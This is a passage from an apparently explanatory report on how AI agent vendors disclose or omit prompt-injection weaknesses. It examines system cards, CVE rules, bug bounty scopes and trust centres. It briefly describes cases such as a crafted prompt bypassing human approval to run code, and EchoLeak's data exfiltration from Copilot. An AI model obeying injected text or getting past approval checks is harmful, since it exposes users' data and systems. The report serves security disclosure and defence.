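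That reason doesn't apply to attack rates, default permissions or repaired flaws. An attacker gains little from learning that a company fixed a particular flaw six months ago. The reason is even weaker once a researcher has published the method, as Guan did, because attackers can then read about it while some customers still run the old version.

### Candour costs sales

A company that publishes its agent's weaknesses may lose sales and face legal risks that silent rivals avoid. If one vendor reports that 8 percent of attacks succeed against its agent and another reports nothing, a buyer may choose the second agent even if it is less secure. The first vendor's report also creates a record that it knew about the weakness, which a customer's lawyer could use after a theft.

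This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Mamirov and colleagues list competitive pressure among the causes of poor documentation. Sidhpurwala and colleagues write that some companies release only enough information to stay competitive, and that readers might interpret a documented risk as negligence. Neither paper identifies a lost sale or a lawsuit that resulted from a disclosure. The gaps in the 2025 AI Agent Index don't establish which explanation is right, since some companies may have had no results to publish.

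Neglect could also explain the omissions. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36 percent) had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. They think this is probably because many AI vendors are young companies that put growth ahead of security processes. A company that only wanted to hide its flaws from customers would still benefit from private reports, so the lack of a channel suggests neglect rather than concealment.

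Some companies also publish results that make them look bad, such as Opus 4.8's decline in computer use and Astra's failure rate on an outside benchmark. Competition may encourage companies that are ahead to disclose their results. Anthropic's cards, for example, include rivals' results on a benchmark where its own models do best. If good results lead companies to publish, a missing figure is a mild warning to buyers.

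Liability can also be a reason either to disclose a weakness or to omit it. Because Anthropic published a warning about its GitHub action, it can argue that users who opened the action to strangers had accepted the risk. A company that knew of a flaw and gave no warning would find that argument harder to make.

Internal documents or sales figures from before and after a disclosure would be better evidence than any of this. Meanwhile, large customers could give developers a stronger reason to disclose weaknesses by requiring the same test results from every bidder.

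### Developers report the flaw somewhere else

Information missing from a system card may be in a help page, an advisory or the CVE catalogue. This excuses the omissions only if those sources cover what the cards leave out.

A CVE number works well when a flaw belongs to particular versions of a product, because an administrator can check which version is installed and know what to do. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists a flaw in GitLab, a platform for managing code, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record gives the affected versions and the three releases that fixed it, 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* includes a 2026 flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass human approval and run code on the agent's machine. Users of versions before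 0.8.5 needed to upgrade.

A model's general susceptibility to injection doesn't fit this format. It doesn't start in one version and end in another, and an attack that fails once may work on the next try. Many products may use the same model, and the developer can change the model on its own servers without giving customers a new version number.

The CVE Program's rules also exclude some injections. A way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A new wording that gets past Microsoft's injection filter would therefore probably not qualify by itself. EchoLeak was a stronger case because the researchers demonstrated a complete route for getting data out of Copilot, including faults in how it handled links and images.

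Under another rule, when products inherit a problem from a technology they use, each vulnerable product gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that technology, and otherwise one number covers them all. A single number for "language models follow hostile text" would be useless to an administrator. Separate numbers make more sense because a product can limit the damage by restricting what its model can access. The title of NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* expresses the same preference.

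Even flaws that have numbers can be hard to find. A companion catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by type and has an entry for prompt injection. But according to the guidance reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, indirect injection may have a different root cause and belong under another type. Microsoft describes EchoLeak as "command injection" in its record, so a customer who searched the descriptions for "prompt injection" could miss one of the best-known examples.

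The poor fit explains some missing entries, but it doesn't give companies a general exemption. The rules forbid refusing a CVE number solely because a product uses AI or runs in the cloud, and advise assigning one when a case remains unclear. In October 2025, the AI working group presented the CVE Board with a draft guide on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a number.

### How a server repair can pass unannounced

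Many software suppliers assign CVE numbers for their own products. The CVE Program advises them to disclose a flaw and give it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if customers or others need to act or assess their risk. Otherwise, disclosure is optional. When a company repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and the company makes the first judgement about whether the potential harm was significant. If it decides not to disclose the flaw and nobody else is expected to, the rules forbid it to assign a number. A company can therefore find and fix a serious flaw without creating any public record of it.

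Outside researchers are the main check on this. Once a flaw is public, the supplier has 72 hours to respond to a request to assign the flaw a number. If the supplier declines or doesn't answer, a supervising organisation in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else assign the number.

Google's handling of a flaw in Dialogflow CX shows how much depends on the company's judgement. Google didn't assign the flaw a number, although Varonis advised customers to check their chatbots for suspicious edits. The flaw therefore seems to meet the test of requiring others to assess their risk. The current rules took effect on 25 August 2026, after the flaw was fixed, and don't apply retroactively to existing records, so they don't show that Google broke a rule. But they suggest that it should assign a number to a similar flaw today.

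Microsoft's CVE entries for Copilot show that a company can publish a record even when customers don't need to act. The CVE Board planned to propose a panel on such "no-action CVEs" and cloud vulnerabilities for a 2025 conference, so the issue was familiar well before many of these cases.

AI companies may soon have more influence over these decisions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* quotes a specialist who mentions Anthropic as a potential numbering authority because it has used its models to find vulnerabilities. If Anthropic's remit covered its own products, flaws in Claude's browser extension might get numbers faster, but Anthropic would be the first to decide on reports about them.

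### What bug bounties accept

A bug bounty pays researchers who report flaws, and a vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how to report them, with or without payment. Piao and colleagues collected such policies from the 168 vendors in their sample that had some reporting channel. Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18 percent) mentioned AI risks at all. The researchers then recorded which types of AI flaw the policies accepted:

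| Type of flaw | Declared in scope |
|---|---|
| Breaches of ordinary security goals | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause an error) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

The percentages can't be shares of all 264 vendors, because most never mentioned AI. They are probably shares of the policies that took a position on each type. More than a quarter of those policies apparently excluded prompt injection.

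Vendors tend to accept a report when the flaw has a familiar security consequence, such as exposing data, and to reject it when the model only produces bad output. An agent sending a confidential file to the wrong Mike doesn't fit clearly into either category, because it exposes data but involves no attacker and perhaps no repeatable bug.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into 46 that clarify which AI reports they accept, 115 that don't mention AI reports, and 103 "restrictive" ones that reject them or have no reporting channel. The label "restrictive" is somewhat misleading, because if all 96 vendors without a channel are in that group, only seven had a channel and rejected AI reports. A researcher reporting an injection is much more likely to face an unclear policy, or none, than an explicit refusal.

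Customers also don't learn about a vulnerability through a bounty unless the company publishes the result. In the Comment and Control case, the companies paid Guan but didn't issue an advisory. Some reporting terms may restrict what a researcher can do with a finding. The CVE Program requires companies that assign CVE numbers to offer a way to request one without accepting terms that obstruct its assignment or publication.

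### Trust centres and a link from the card

Corporate buyers can also consult a trust centre, a website where a vendor collects its certificates, policies and audit summaries. Buyers can use it to learn how a company manages security, but it doesn't necessarily include tests of an agent. Most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had a documented compliance standard but no published safety results.

Sources outside the system card therefore cover only some of what it omits, and customers have to know where to look. For instance, an administrator assessing Claude in Chrome in July 2026 would have found no mention of the forged click in Anthropic's system card or on its help page.

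For companies that can't keep a card continuously up to date, Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest linking the card to a public list of the security and safety flaws fixed in that version. A link would take little work and would give customers one place to start. But they would limit the list to components named in the card, so if Anthropic's card named only the model, the list could leave out flaws in the browser extension.
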